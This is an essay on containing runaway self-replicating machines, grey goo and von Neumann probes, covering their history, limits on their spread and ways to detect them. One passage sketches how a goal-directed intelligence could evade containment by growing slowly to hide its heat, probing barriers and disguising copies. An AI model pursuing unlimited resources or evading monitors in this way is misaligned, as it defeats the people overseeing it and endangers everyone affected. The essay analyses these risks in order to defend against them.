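# Containing an expanding replicator: barriers, defenders and gatekeepers against grey goo and self-replicating probes

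## Runaway replicators and the problem of containing them

A replicator is a machine or organism that makes working copies of itself from materials around it. Bacteria and rabbits are familiar replicators. The feared kind, which nobody has yet built, is a machine that could feed on almost anything and copy itself without help until nothing usable remained. On Earth, the usual example is grey goo, a swarm of microscopic robots that consumes the living world. In space, it is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that travels to another star, copies itself from local material and sends the copies onward.

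Both are examples of an expanding hostile optimiser, a system that keeps seizing matter and energy for its own goal at everyone else's expense. "Hostile" describes the system's effect; the system may have no mind. Containment means stopping such a system, or at least keeping some territory out of its reach, when the defender's resources are limited and the replicators' are growing. Most of the literature on containment is theoretical, and its figures for artificial replicators are design estimates because there are no such replicators to measure.

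### From self-copying automata to grey goo

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the idea of a self-replicating machine its first rigorous form in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He wanted machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems, and he looked to living things for a way to get them. His design, as Taylor and Dorin describe it in *From Idea to Reality* (2020), has three units and an information tape. The building unit reads the tape and constructs whatever machine it describes. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the control unit coordinates the other two. Given a tape that describes the whole machine, the machine builds a second one and supplies it with a copy of the tape. Copying the tape as well as reading it solves an old problem, because a tape that had to contain a complete description of itself would never end.

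Copying errors on the tape pass to the offspring, so a line of these machines could evolve. Von Neumann wanted this because it would allow machines to become more complex. But it could also make replicators harder to contain, because later generations may differ from the design the defence was prepared for.

His theory left out fuel, energy and self-repair, and he finished a detailed design only for a machine on an abstract grid of cells. But a remark he made in 1949 about the origin of life also applies to containment. He said that once a single self-reproducing thing exists, "there will be many of them, at least if the milieu is reasonable". Much of the work on containment tries to make the environment unsuitable for replication.

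The idea reached a wider public slowly. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) trace it from a lecture printed in 1951, through a 1955 *Scientific American* article, to the 1966 edited edition of von Neumann's work. They also report that in 1970 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed three large engineering projects for replicators as thought experiments.

Dyson gave his warning in a lecture at Birkbeck College, London, on 16 May 1972, according to Impearls (2002), the weblog that later republished the text. In *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, Dyson (2002) imagined a single "egg machine" whose descendants would grow into an industrial complex able to do economic work on any scale. Used unwisely, he said, the technology "offers a rapid road to ecological disaster". He mainly suggested that people might strictly limit such machines on Earth and let them multiply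 on the Moon, on Mars and among the asteroids, where they could not harm Earth's ecology. He also assumed that the machines' programs would always remain under human control, and did not say what would happen otherwise.

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler applied the same machines to the search for extraterrestrial life. He argued that a civilisation that launched even one self-copying probe would fill the galaxy with copies in a short time compared with the galaxy's age. Since no probes are here, he concluded that no such civilisation exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman disputed this. Whoever was right, Dyson's answer was no longer reassuring, because distance does not contain a replicator that can travel.

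In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described how replicators could threaten life on Earth. He expected engineers to build "assemblers", molecular machines that put products together atom by atom, and warned that an assembler able to copy itself in the open could outcompete living things. Artificial plants could crowd out real ones with inedible foliage, and tough omnivorous "bacteria" could spread on the wind and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This scenario became known as grey goo, although the replicators need not be grey or gooey. Drexler wrote that they could easily be too tough, small and fast to stop, "at least if we make no preparation".

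### The change of view in "Safe exponential manufacturing"

In 1986 Drexler warned about accidents with assemblers. Over the next two decades, he and the others closest to the subject came to think that an accident was the less likely route to runaway replication.

The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas made the first attempt to quantify the scenario in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He preferred the term ecophagy, the consumption of an ecosystem by replicators. He judged that machines capable of it were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", because a robot that can digest every kind of living matter is very hard to design. He thought one could come from either a long, purposeful effort or deliberate experiments aimed at creating general-purpose artificial life.

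As an alternative to the free-roaming assembler, *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) proposed a relatively large, self-contained factory under central control. "Safe exponential manufacturing" (Phoenix and Drexler, 2004) then made the general case. In exponential manufacturing, production systems make more production systems, so capacity multiplies. Phoenix and Drexler argued that a factory whose tools cannot move about, use natural resources or mutate can be just as productive as the small self-copying machines that early proposals had assumed were necessary. Such a factory would also be simpler and more efficient, as *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) explained to general readers that same month. An ordinary manufacturer would therefore have no reason to build anything close to grey goo.

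The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which published Phoenix and Treder's proposal, listed what a manufacturer would have to add. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes the list:

- mobility, to travel through the environment
- a shell thin enough to be practical that keeps out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light
- control, meaning a complete set of blueprints and the computers to interpret them
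- metabolism, to break random chemicals down into simple feedstock
- fabrication, to turn the feedstock into new machinery

A factory's fabricators have only the last of these, and they stop working when removed from the factory. The Center concluded that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk" of accidentally producing grey goo, and that the real danger was criminally irresponsible misuse.

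The argument does not fully support that conclusion, because it covers factories of the safe design but not a laboratory that builds a foraging replicator for research and then loses control of it. That case is close to the second route Freitas described in 2000. He had called for an immediate international moratorium on such experiments, at least where they used nonbiological hardware, and Phoenix and Drexler also thought governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. If its engineering is right, the 2004 paper did show that a society can have the benefits of molecular manufacturing without letting replicators loose, so a ban on free-living replicators would sacrifice few of those benefits.

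### An accident, a weapon, or a directed expansion

How hard a replicator is to contain depends a good deal on how it got out.

An accidental outbreak probably begins in one place, with a machine that nobody designed to evade pursuit. Its makers can give defenders the blueprints, and defenders can study a captured specimen. A method that disables one replicator should disable the rest, unless they have mutated.

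Some of those advantages disappear when the replicator is a weapon. An attacker can choose a design that resists known countermeasures and release it in many places at once. Freitas estimated in 2000 that replicators drifting at about the average wind speed would need roughly 30 days to cover the globe from a single release site, but only about six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced ones.

Motive is the weak point of this scenario. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw essentially no military value in grey goo and only limited value to terrorists, and Phoenix and Drexler expected that other weapons would be easier to build and would attract more investment. Grey goo could also consume the country that released it, which makes it a poor weapon of war. The Center did think it could be used for blackmail, and it worried that hobbyists like those who write computer viruses might release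 many modified versions. A defender would then face a series of designs, each needing its own response.

The hardest case is a replicator directed by an intelligence with its own goal. The argument that nobody has much reason to build free replicators does not apply here, because copying itself is the obvious means for a system whose goal takes unlimited matter and energy. The system need not be hostile. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), which Freitas and Merkle cite as an early treatment of the theme, a network of automatic factories keeps stripping the planet of minerals after a war because the survivors cannot communicate to it that the war is over.

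This case is difficult because a directed replicator can adapt. A defence that works against a fixed design today will probably work tomorrow, because the design meets it in the same way every time, but a directed replicator can learn from its failures and work out any fixed rule the defender follows. For example, Freitas's case for early detection rests partly on waste heat, since replicators that grow faster run hotter. An intelligence that knew this could grow slowly, or stop growing for a while. It could also probe a barrier for gaps before attacking, keep reserves far from the fighting, or disguise its copies as something that a checkpoint lets through.

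An intelligence with a goal is in one respect easier to contain than a mindless replicator, because it may decide that a territory isn't worth the effort of taking. Mindless replicators can also adapt, though more slowly and without foresight. If copies vary and the variation is heritable, a defence that kills most of them leaves the resistant ones to breed. For this reason, the Foresight Guidelines, a safety code that the Foresight Institute completed in 2000, recommend encrypting a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it.

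### What exists today

No free-living artificial replicator of the feared kind exists, and neither does the manufacturing technology Drexler had in mind. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, reported that atomically precise manufacturing did not exist and that some researchers doubted it ever could. In its favour, they cited ribosomes, the structures in living cells that assemble proteins from genetic instructions. They also cited scanning tunnelling microscopes, which can already move single atoms into place, though neither these microscopes nor ribosomes are close to a robot that gathers its own materials.

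The nearest biological concern is mirror bacteria. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. No laboratory has reported making one. Viruses, predators and immune systems work by fitting molecules of a particular shape, so they might fail against mirror bacteria. Researchers are concerned enough to have begun thinking about shelters.

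Mirror bacteria also weaken a reassurance that Phoenix and Drexler could rely on in 2004, that it is difficult to pack mobility, a shell, control, metabolism and fabrication into one tiny device. Many ordinary bacteria already have all five, so someone who built a mirror version of one would not have to invent any of them. The mirror bacterium would still need food that it could digest.

### The problem of the last survivor

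Fighting replicators differs from fighting most other things in that destroying nearly all of them may achieve very little. Drexler's own illustration, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, shows why. A replicator in a bottle of chemicals builds a copy in 1,000 seconds, the two then build two more, and after ten hours there are over 68 billion. Suppose a defender destroys every one of them except one. If there is still food, the population is back to 68 billion ten hours later. Destroying 99.9999 per cent would set it back by about 20 doublings, or five and a half hours. (These two figures are simple arithmetic from Drexler's example, which was itself hypothetical.)

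Suppose each of *N* replicators independently has a small chance *p* of escaping a sweep. The chance that none escapes is about e^(−*pN*). If a sweep misses one replicator in 68 billion on average, it has only a 37 per cent chance of eliminating a population of 68 billion. Raising that chance to 99 per cent requires a miss rate of about one in seven trillion. Real escapes are not independent, since replicators that a sweep misses will often share a hiding place, but clearing a larger population still requires a proportionally lower miss rate.

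A surviving replicator can restart the expansion, but it may be damaged, stranded without food, or found by a later patrol. In a standard model of random births and deaths, if the defence destroys replicators at rate *d* while they copy themselves at a higher rate *b*, the line of a single survivor dies out with probability *d*/*b*, and the lines of *n* survivors all die out with probability (*d*/*b*)^*n*. A defence that kills at half the rate of copying therefore has an even chance of eliminating the line of one survivor, and about one chance in a thousand of eliminating the lines of ten. If it kills at least as fast as they copy, they eventually die out however many there are. This is a good reason to keep a defence running after the first sweep. Drexler calls a permanent, automatic version an active shield.

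### Where a defender can intervene

The earliest chance to contain a replicator comes before it is built, when someone decides whether a machine may copy itself and under what conditions. The Foresight Guidelines say that artificial replicators must not be capable of replicating in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Freitas and Merkle describe two ways to ensure this. The machine can depend on an artificial "vitamin" that is not found in nature, or on instructions broadcast by a transmitter. Containment at this stage takes the fewest resources, but it relies on the cooperation of everyone able to build a replicator. Freitas conceded in 2006 that no ban would bind all groups for all time, noting that outlaw states and drug users already obtain prohibited things. He therefore also wanted monitoring and defences.

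Those matter most during early growth, while the replicators are few and close together. In Drexler's example, an hour's delay leaves about twelve times as many replicators to find. Freitas concluded in 2000 that every scenario he examined appeared to allow early detection by vigilant monitoring, but his scenarios did not include an opponent trying to hide from it.

If early clearance fails, the defender faces a front, the moving edge of the region the replicators have reached. The replicators have used up much of what they feed on behind the front, so growth comes to depend on reaching new ground. Freitas noted that a population active only at its perimeter may grow at most polynomially, which is far slower than exponential growth. A defender can try to clear or patrol a strip ahead of the front, but the strip has to be continuous and wide enough that nothing drifts or flies across it.

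The last option is to give up the territory outside and defend a smaller, walled refuge, with a gatekeeper to inspect whatever has to come in. The length of the wall no longer depends on how far the replicators have spread, but the wall has to hold for as long as any of them remain active outside, and a single one that gets through will find fresh material inside.

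## How fast replicators can spread, and what slows them

How long a defender has to respond depends on how fast the replicators spread. Most of the figures for Earth come from Freitas, who in 2000 calculated separately how long replicators would need to copy themselves, travel, gather scarce elements and shed waste heat. The slowest of these processes limits how fast they can spread. All his figures for artificial replicators are design estimates.

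### Copying

While food and space last, a mass *M*₀ of replicators grows to *M*₀e^(*t*/τ) after a time *t*, where τ is the replication time. Freitas starts with a single machine of about 70 million atoms, weighing 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. He found it hard to imagine anything much simpler that could digest every kind of living matter. Growth ends when the carbon runs out. The world's living things weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and are 23 per cent carbon, so replicators built mainly of carbon could reach about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. That is 7 × 10³² times the starting mass, and taking the natural logarithm of this ratio shows that the whole conversion takes about 76 replication times.

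Freitas starts his estimate of the replication time from Drexler's design for a molecular arm that puts a million pieces in place each second. A machine with two such arms might copy itself in about 100 seconds, and at that rate replicators would consume the biosphere in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. Arms that moved a hundred times faster might cut the replication time to one second, but they would run much hotter and make more mistakes, and Freitas thought this probably unachievable. With the 1,000-second replication time that Drexler calculated for a general-purpose manufacturing system, the same growth would take 21 hours. The fastest bacteria have been measured dividing every 900 to 1,200 seconds, but only on a narrow diet and under the right conditions.

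These times are for continuous growth, in which every part starts working as soon as it is finished. If a machine must be complete before it starts copying itself, the population only doubles in each τ, and the conversion takes about 109 replication times, or three hours at 100 seconds each.

The size of the first release makes less difference than one might expect. An attacker who started with a kilogram of replicators would still need about 35 replication times, a little under half as many as if they started with a single machine.

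### Travelling

The replicators could not travel far in two hours. Wind-borne machines moving at about 10 metres per second need a month to cover the globe from one release site. That time falls with the square root of the number of sites, so a hundred evenly spaced sites cut it to three days and a million cut it to 40 minutes. On these figures, travel takes longer than copying unless there are at least about 70,000 sites. An attacker with a fleet of aircraft might release replicators at that many sites, but a laboratory accident would not.

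An outbreak from one site also stops growing exponentially quite soon, once only the replicators near its edge still have food. If the front moves outward at a steady speed *v*, it encloses an area of π*v*²*t*² after time *t*, so the total mass grows as the square of time, or as the cube in three dimensions. This is the polynomial growth that Freitas expected at a front. An exponential population always takes the same time to double, while one that grows as *t*² takes another 0.41*t*, which is about four days for an outbreak that is ten days old.

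Freitas puts the living matter on land at about 10 kg per square metre. With τ at 100 seconds and a front moving at wind speed, the descendants of one machine would use up all the living matter within reach in less than two hours, when the front is about 65 km out. From then on, the speed of the front would limit their growth. With τ at 1,000 seconds, they would reach this limit after about 19 hours and 700 km. In both cases travel takes up nearly all of the month, and copying ten times faster saves less than a day. (This is simple arithmetic from his figures and assumes the wind blows equally in all directions, which real wind does not do.) Once the front limits growth, a defender who keeps the outbreak in one piece has to keep up with the front's speed rather than the replicators' growth rate, so a barrier is at least conceivable.

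### Scarce elements

A replicator also has to find its ingredients in the right proportions. The molecular machine parts that engineers had designed by 2000 used eight elements, and Freitas compared the share of each in the designs with its share in living matter and in the Earth's crust. Carbon, oxygen and hydrogen are plentiful. Sulphur is the scarcest relative to need, making up 3.7 to 8 per cent of the designs but only about 0.2 per cent of living matter. A replicator waiting for enough sulphur would take 19 to 41 times longer to copy itself. At 41 times, a replication time τ of 100 seconds becomes more than an hour, and converting the biosphere takes three and a half days instead of two hours.

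Freitas treats the shortage as a delay, but it could also limit the replicators' total mass. If they took all their sulphur from living things, they would run out when their mass reached 2 to 5 per cent of the original biomass, and would have to get the rest from soil and rock. Neither obstacle is very reliable, because a designer can choose different materials. One of the parts Freitas examined was already more than 91 per cent carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen.

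### Waste heat

Building things atom by atom gives off heat. Drexler estimated about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product if the designers make no special effort to save energy, around five times what a kilogram of wood releases when it burns. For the whole biosphere that comes to 5 × 10²³ joules. A planet gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it can only radiate more by becoming hotter. The shortest time in which replicators can release an amount of heat *E* without pushing the Earth above a temperature *T* is

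*t* = *E* / (4π*R*²εσ*T*⁴ − *P*),

where *R* is the Earth's radius, *P* is the power of the absorbed sunlight, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and ε is the emissivity, a measure of how well the surface radiates. In Freitas's simplified Earth, which has no greenhouse gases, a warming of about 4°C lets an extra 10¹⁶ watts escape. That is about a thousand times the power that humanity was generating when he wrote. Dividing the heat by the power gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months.

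The times change in direct proportion to the heat released per kilogram:

| Highest mean temperature of the Earth | 0.1 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (about 4°C of warming) | 14 hours | 2 months | 20 months |
| 300 K | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 373 K (water boils) | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

These are better read as times for converting the entire biosphere, because Freitas calculated them from the heat of that whole conversion. He presents them as times for the last doubling alone, which by his own rule would make the whole heat-limited phase twice as long.

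Even 20 months may be too comfortable. Freitas also calculates that burning the whole biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules. Replicators that live on biomass alone cannot give off five times the energy in their food. They would run out of energy before they had built so much, and at the same 4°C limit they could eat everything in about four months. (The four months are arithmetic from his figures, not his own estimate.)

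Heat is still the most important of the four limits because the others can be avoided. More release sites shorten the journey, a different design avoids the scarce elements, and quicker arms speed up copying. None of these reduces the heat per kilogram, and quicker arms increase it. With τ at 100 seconds and a ceiling of 300 K, growth is unrestricted only until the replicators weigh about 5 × 10¹⁰ kg, or 0.001% of the biomass. They reach that mass in less than two hours, but the last 17 or so doublings take months.

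The oceans and land together could absorb 10²³ joules of heat while warming by only about a hundredth of a degree. But the replicators would be on leaves and soil, under a thin layer of still air that conducts heat poorly. Freitas calculates that if this layer is a centimetre thick, eating the biosphere in six months would keep the surface about 4°C warmer than the air above. Eating it in three hours would require a difference of thousands of degrees, so the biomass would burn before the replicators could eat it.

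The real way around the heat limit is to use less energy per kilogram. Drexler thought that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in principle, if nearly every step of the assembly were reversible. The heat limit would then allow a complete conversion in 14 hours with only 4°C of warming, and the speed of copying and travel would again be the main constraint. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. He also doubted that early molecular manufacturing would be much more efficient than enzymes, which evolution has been improving for billions of years. Living things take in about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Freitas's guess seems sensible for early machines, but it isn't a physical limit, and something much better at engineering than people might design a much more efficient replicator.

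Replicators could also stay cool by growing slowly, which would make them harder to detect. But they couldn't grow too slowly, because plants grow back. Freitas estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the world's biomass each year to outpace the regrowth.

A more serious gap is that the heat limit applies only to converting the biosphere, which replicators can destroy without converting. A malicious population could copy itself up to some critical size, then stop copying and start destroying. Freitas also considers "gray dust", airborne machines that build themselves out of air and run on sunlight. At a radius of 275 nanometres, they would copy themselves in about 46 minutes and block out the Sun within two days. Their growth would stop being exponential only after that, when they shade one another, and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in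 the atmosphere. When the sky goes dark, the dust would weigh less than a ten-thousandth of the biosphere, so the heat from building it would hardly matter.

### Thermal censorship

The discussion so far assumes that a replicator can build diamond-like parts at outdoor temperatures. A few years later Freitas began to doubt this. Such parts would be made by mechanosynthesis, in which a tool presses a reactive molecule against a chosen spot so that a bond forms only there. His calculations suggested that this works very reliably at about 80 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, around 300 K, several critical steps have competing reactions that might permanently misplace an atom. In *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship"*, he argued that these errors might prevent diamond-based replicators from copying themselves in the open. A factory could refrigerate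 its workspace, but a microscopic replicator has no room for a refrigerator, spare production lines or equipment to check each step.

The idea is plausible because a replicator must be built very accurately. Suppose that each of its 70 million atoms is placed separately and that each placement fails with probability *p*. The copy is then perfect with probability e^(−70,000,000*p*). An error rate of one in 100 million gives about an even chance of a perfect copy, while one in 10 million gives about one chance in a thousand. A fairly small loss of reliability as the temperature rises could therefore greatly reduce the chance of a perfect copy.

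"Censorship" may be too strong a word. Freitas expected a spoiled copy to stop replication, but a machine that could discard it and start again would only slow down. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a replication time of 100 seconds becomes a little over a day. The argument also covers only machines that build with diamond-like materials. Bacteria copy themselves at room temperature, so it does not apply to mirror bacteria or anything else that uses the chemistry of living cells.

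No one seems to have carried out the study, which was to cost $30,000 over two years, although the Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008) announced a fund whose first goal was to pay for it. The closest thing to an answer is *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008), which Freitas was then preparing with Merkle. It computes 328 reaction steps and 354 possible side reactions for a set of nine tools, and concludes that the reactions should be highly reliable at 80 K and moderately reliable at 300 K. Moderate reliability would probably not be enough for a microscopic replicator if it means an error rate much higher than one in 100 million.

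However, the Foresight Institute's *diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface* reported a simulation, published in February 2006, in which one of these tools placed a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface at both temperatures. This shows that the reaction can work at room temperature, but not that it works 100 million times in a row.

Laboratory work has not yet tested thermal censorship. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, described in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* how they placed pairs of carbon atoms on chosen sites and extended them into four-atom chains. They worked on silicon instead of diamond, and at 4 K, far colder than liquid nitrogen. Their four kinds of step succeeded between 84 and 97 per cent of the time. In one of the most common errors, the tool pulled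 off a neighbouring hydrogen atom, which they think may come from a flexible tool, imprecise positioning or quantum tunnelling. Cold alone evidently doesn't guarantee reliability, and these error rates are millions of times too high for a replicator that can tolerate only about one error in 100 million. But they come from an early apparatus and are weak evidence of what a mature one could do at higher temperatures. It would be rash to plan a defence around thermal censorship while it remains an untested hypothesis.

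### Probes between the stars

The distinction between copying and travelling matters even more for von Neumann probes. The Milky Way has about 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars, and 38 doublings are enough to produce a probe for each of them. At 600 years per generation, that would take about 23,000 years. But the galaxy is around 100,000 light-years across, so the probes could not reach every star in that time even at the speed of light. Exponential growth therefore has to give way to an expanding front, limited by travel speed. The number of stars behind the front grows with the cube of time at first, then with the square once the front has outgrown the thickness of the galactic disc.

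In their dispute with Tipler, Sagan and Newman argued that runaway probes would by now have consumed a huge fraction of the galaxy's raw materials. The website Centauri Dreams points out that they reached this conclusion by assuming a much higher replication rate than Tipler did. The replication rate strongly affects how thoroughly probes use up the systems they have reached, but it has less effect on how soon they reach new ones.

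The speed of the front is easy to work out. Suppose that each probe travels a distance *d* at speed *v*, then spends a time *B* building copies, which travel on by the same distance. Each stage takes *d*/*v* + *B*, so the front moves at

*v*(front) = *d* / (*d*/*v* + *B*).

Take hops of 10 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1*c*), with 500 years of building at each stop. The building time comes from a probe that Freitas designed in 1980, which needed so long mainly because it was slow to collect fuel. Each stage then takes 100 years of travel and 500 of building, and the front moves at about 0.017*c*. It crosses the galaxy in about 6 million years. Changing one number at a time shows what matters:

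| Hop (light-years) | Probe speed | Building time (years) | Front speed | Time to cross 100,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1*c* | 500 | 0.017*c* | 6 million years |
| 10 | 0.99*c* | 500 | 0.020*c* | 5.1 million years |
| 10 | 0.1*c* | 50 | 0.067*c* | 1.5 million years |
| 100 | 0.1*c* | 500 | 0.067*c* | 1.5 million years |
| 1,000 | 0.1*c* | 500 | 0.095*c* | 1.05 million years |

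When hops are short, making probes ten times faster barely speeds up the expansion, because most of the time goes into building the next generation. Building probes faster or making longer hops speeds it up much more. These times are somewhat too short, because they assume that every hop succeeds and that the stars lie in a straight line.

Published estimates vary far more widely. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) cites a range of 50 million to one billion years for a civilisation to settle the galactic disc in ships much slower than light. With the worked case's 10-light-year hops and 0.1*c* ships, this range implies stops of about 5,000 to 100,000 years at each star. That might be reasonable for settlers who wait until a new world is full before moving on, but it seems much too slow for a machine whose only purpose is to spread.

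Armstrong and Sandberg propose building a very large launcher at home and sending a probe directly to each target, without intermediate hops. They argue that a longer trip only adds coasting time between speeding up and slowing down. Building time then delays the expansion two or three times instead of thousands of times, so the expansion moves at nearly the speed of the probes. Crossing the galaxy at half the speed of light would take 200,000 years. A defender may have no advancing front to block, because the probes skip the stars in between.

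Their targets are other galaxies. The launcher does the work of accelerating the probes, so a probe needs fuel only for braking. The probe's rocket therefore determines how fast it can go:

| Braking rocket | Speed | Launch mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 0.5*c* | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 0.8*c* | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
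| Antimatter | 0.99*c* | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The launch time is how long the launcher would need the Sun's entire output, assuming it captures a third of that energy. It includes spare probes, with two for each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 0.99*c*, where a speck of dust could destroy a probe. Armstrong and Sandberg expected lower speeds inside a galaxy because dust is much thicker there.

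The six-hour figure depends heavily on the assumption that the copying part weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg base this weight on a comparison with seeds and acorns, and no one has designed such a machine. Freitas's 1980 replicator weighed 500 tonnes. With that payload, the six hours become 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the journey.

To power the launcher, they would take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors. The first square kilometre of collectors would power the mining of material for more, and growth would be exponential until the planet was gone after 31 years. Most of the mass would leave in the last four. They mention that cooling the planet's core might be a problem, but heat is probably a larger obstacle than they allow. If even one per cent of the energy used in those four years heated Mercury, its surface would have to reach roughly 4,000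 K to radiate the heat away, which is hot enough to boil iron. Keeping the surface at 1,000 K would make the work take more than a thousand years. Both figures are rough calculations from their assumptions. As on Earth, heat would end exponential growth long before the material ran out, but a thousand-year delay matters little to an expansion that takes hundreds of thousands of years.

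## Detecting an outbreak and clearing it

The heat that slows replicators down on Earth also gives them away. If building a kilogram of replicators releases 100 megajoules, as Drexler estimated, then a kilogram of them with a replication time of 100 seconds gives off a megawatt. A single machine would take a little over an hour to grow into that kilogram. About 12 minutes later there would be a tonne, giving off a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station. (This is simple arithmetic from Freitas's figures.)

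Freitas therefore wanted geostationary satellites to monitor the Earth's surface in infrared for new hot spots, backed by samplers on land, at sea and in the air. His critics had some doubts about whether this monitoring would work, and many more about whether defenders could stop an outbreak once it was detected.

### What a watcher could see

Freitas's best-known threshold, much cruder than a hot spot, is a rise of about 4°C in the Earth's average temperature, which he took as roughly what climatologists in 2000 would notice at once. With τ at 100 seconds, about 10 billion kilograms of replicators, or 0.0002 per cent of the world's biomass, would give off enough heat to cause that rise.

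The cryptographer Hal Finney thought this standard absurd. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, Finney (2000) imagined people who had just lost New York reassuring each other that the planet hadn't warmed by four degrees yet. Robert Bradbury had commented on drafts of the paper and defended most of it, but in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Bradbury (2000) agreed with Finney on this point. He explained that the paper was only meant to set outer limits, and that in practice people would notice an outbreak much sooner.

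That is good news if the outbreak starts in one place. Finney's more serious objection was that an attacker could release replicators in a very large number of places, so that they all grow at once. He calculated that with τ at 100 seconds, the replicators would need only six or seven doublings, or about ten minutes, to go from producing enough heat to warm the planet by 4°C to producing enough to boil water everywhere. Freitas's formula gives between five and six doublings, which hardly changes the conclusion.

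Both temperatures are ones at which the Earth would eventually settle, so neither would arrive that quickly. The heat that corresponds to 4°C of warming would take about six days to warm the atmosphere by one degree. The delay makes defence harder, because the replicators would be far past the threshold before a thermometer showed it. The Earth's average temperature is therefore useless as an alarm for fast replicators, and a watcher has to look for local signs.

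Bradbury expected replicators to grow unevenly and produce many hot spots, because deserts, ice and most of the ocean contain little for them to consume. He also proposed a worldwide network of briefcase-sized mass spectrometers, linked by satellite like the seismometers used to detect nuclear tests. The spectrometers would detect changes in the gases in air and water, including nitrogen compounds that replicators would probably release as they digested living matter.

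Finney answered that defenders might destroy a few hundred hot spots, but not millions or billions. He added that better sensors would not help much, because an exponentially growing population that is obvious now was undetectable a few minutes or an hour ago. A sensor that is *n* times more sensitive detects the population τ ln *n* earlier, so a thousandfold improvement adds less than 12 minutes of warning when τ is 100 seconds and almost two hours when it is 1,000 seconds.

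I think Finney was right about a fast replicator that starts in very many places. But when an accident happens in one place, the wind takes weeks to spread the replicators, so a hot spot is still a useful warning.

Freitas also proposed using heat to detect replicators on the sea floor. He called these "grey plankton" and imagined them growing on methane deposits before moving to the land. Instruments could easily detect a warming of 1°C over a depth of 100 metres. In still water, this corresponds to an extra heat flow of 0.005 watts per square metre, or 2 × 10¹² watts over the whole seabed. With τ at 1,000 seconds, about 20 million kilograms of replicators would produce that much heat. By then they would have used less than a billionth of the carbon available to them in the ocean.

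This threshold is probably too optimistic. By Freitas's figures, the Earth's interior already sends up about 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times as much heat as the replicators would produce at that threshold. In still water, the Earth's heat would create a temperature difference of 10°C over 100 metres. The real ocean has nothing close to that difference, so currents must carry the heat away, and they would do the same with heat from replicators. Sampling seems more promising because, if the 20 million kilograms of replicators were spread evenly, the bottom millimetre of water would contain about as many replicators as natural cells of a similar size.

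Soil is harder to search, because a cubic metre holds around 2 × 10¹³ aerobic bacteria. But the replicators Freitas imagined there would also be slow. His "grey lichens" are made from the common elements of rock and run on sunlight. Even if they covered all the land, they would need about 2.6 years to match the mass of the world's living things. He expected regular sampling to find them long before that, since they should be easy to tell apart from rock grains and microbes.

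### Grey dust

Freitas's grey dust, which builds itself out of air in about 2,750 seconds (46 minutes), gives much less time. He defines full opacity as the point at which the particles' combined cross-section equals the area of the Earth. (Some particles would be in the shadow of others, so at that point they would block about 63 per cent of direct sunlight, not all of it.)

Freitas thought that existing instruments could detect a dimming of 1 per cent, which the dust would cause after 1.85 days. The dust would then need to grow only a hundredfold to reach full opacity, which would take τ ln 100, or about 3.5 hours.

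Air samplers could give more warning. At full opacity, each cubic metre of air would hold about 500 million particles weighing only 0.085 milligrams in total, not much more than the dust in the air of an industrial city. Particle counters in computer-chip factories can detect ten particles per cubic metre. On that basis, Freitas suggested that better monitors might detect the particles at less than a hundred-millionth of their total mass at full opacity.

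The difficulty is that a chip factory has very clean air. Ordinary country air contains some 20 million particles per cubic metre, so the monitor has to recognise replicators as well as count particles. Suppose that it can, and that it examines a million particles. It then has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one replicator if they make up three in a million. Grey dust would reach that level in country air about 12 hours before full opacity. (This is arithmetic from Freitas's figures. No such monitor exists.)

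The table compares the thresholds. The last column ignores the limits that heat and shade would eventually impose.

| Sign | Replicators worldwide when it appears | Replication time | Time to grow a further hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough heat for 4°C of global warming | 10 billion kg | 100 s | 8 minutes |
| Sunlight dimmed by 1 per cent | 4 billion kg | 2,750 s | 3.5 hours |
| Sea floor warmed by 1°C, in still water | 20 million kg | 1,000 s | 77 minutes |
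| Grey dust in a highly discriminating air monitor | 4,000 kg | 2,750 s | 3.5 hours |

Freitas's two-day timetable also leaves out travel time. Dust from a single release would darken the sky near its source first, so people elsewhere would have much longer than 3.5 hours to respond.

### The dragnet

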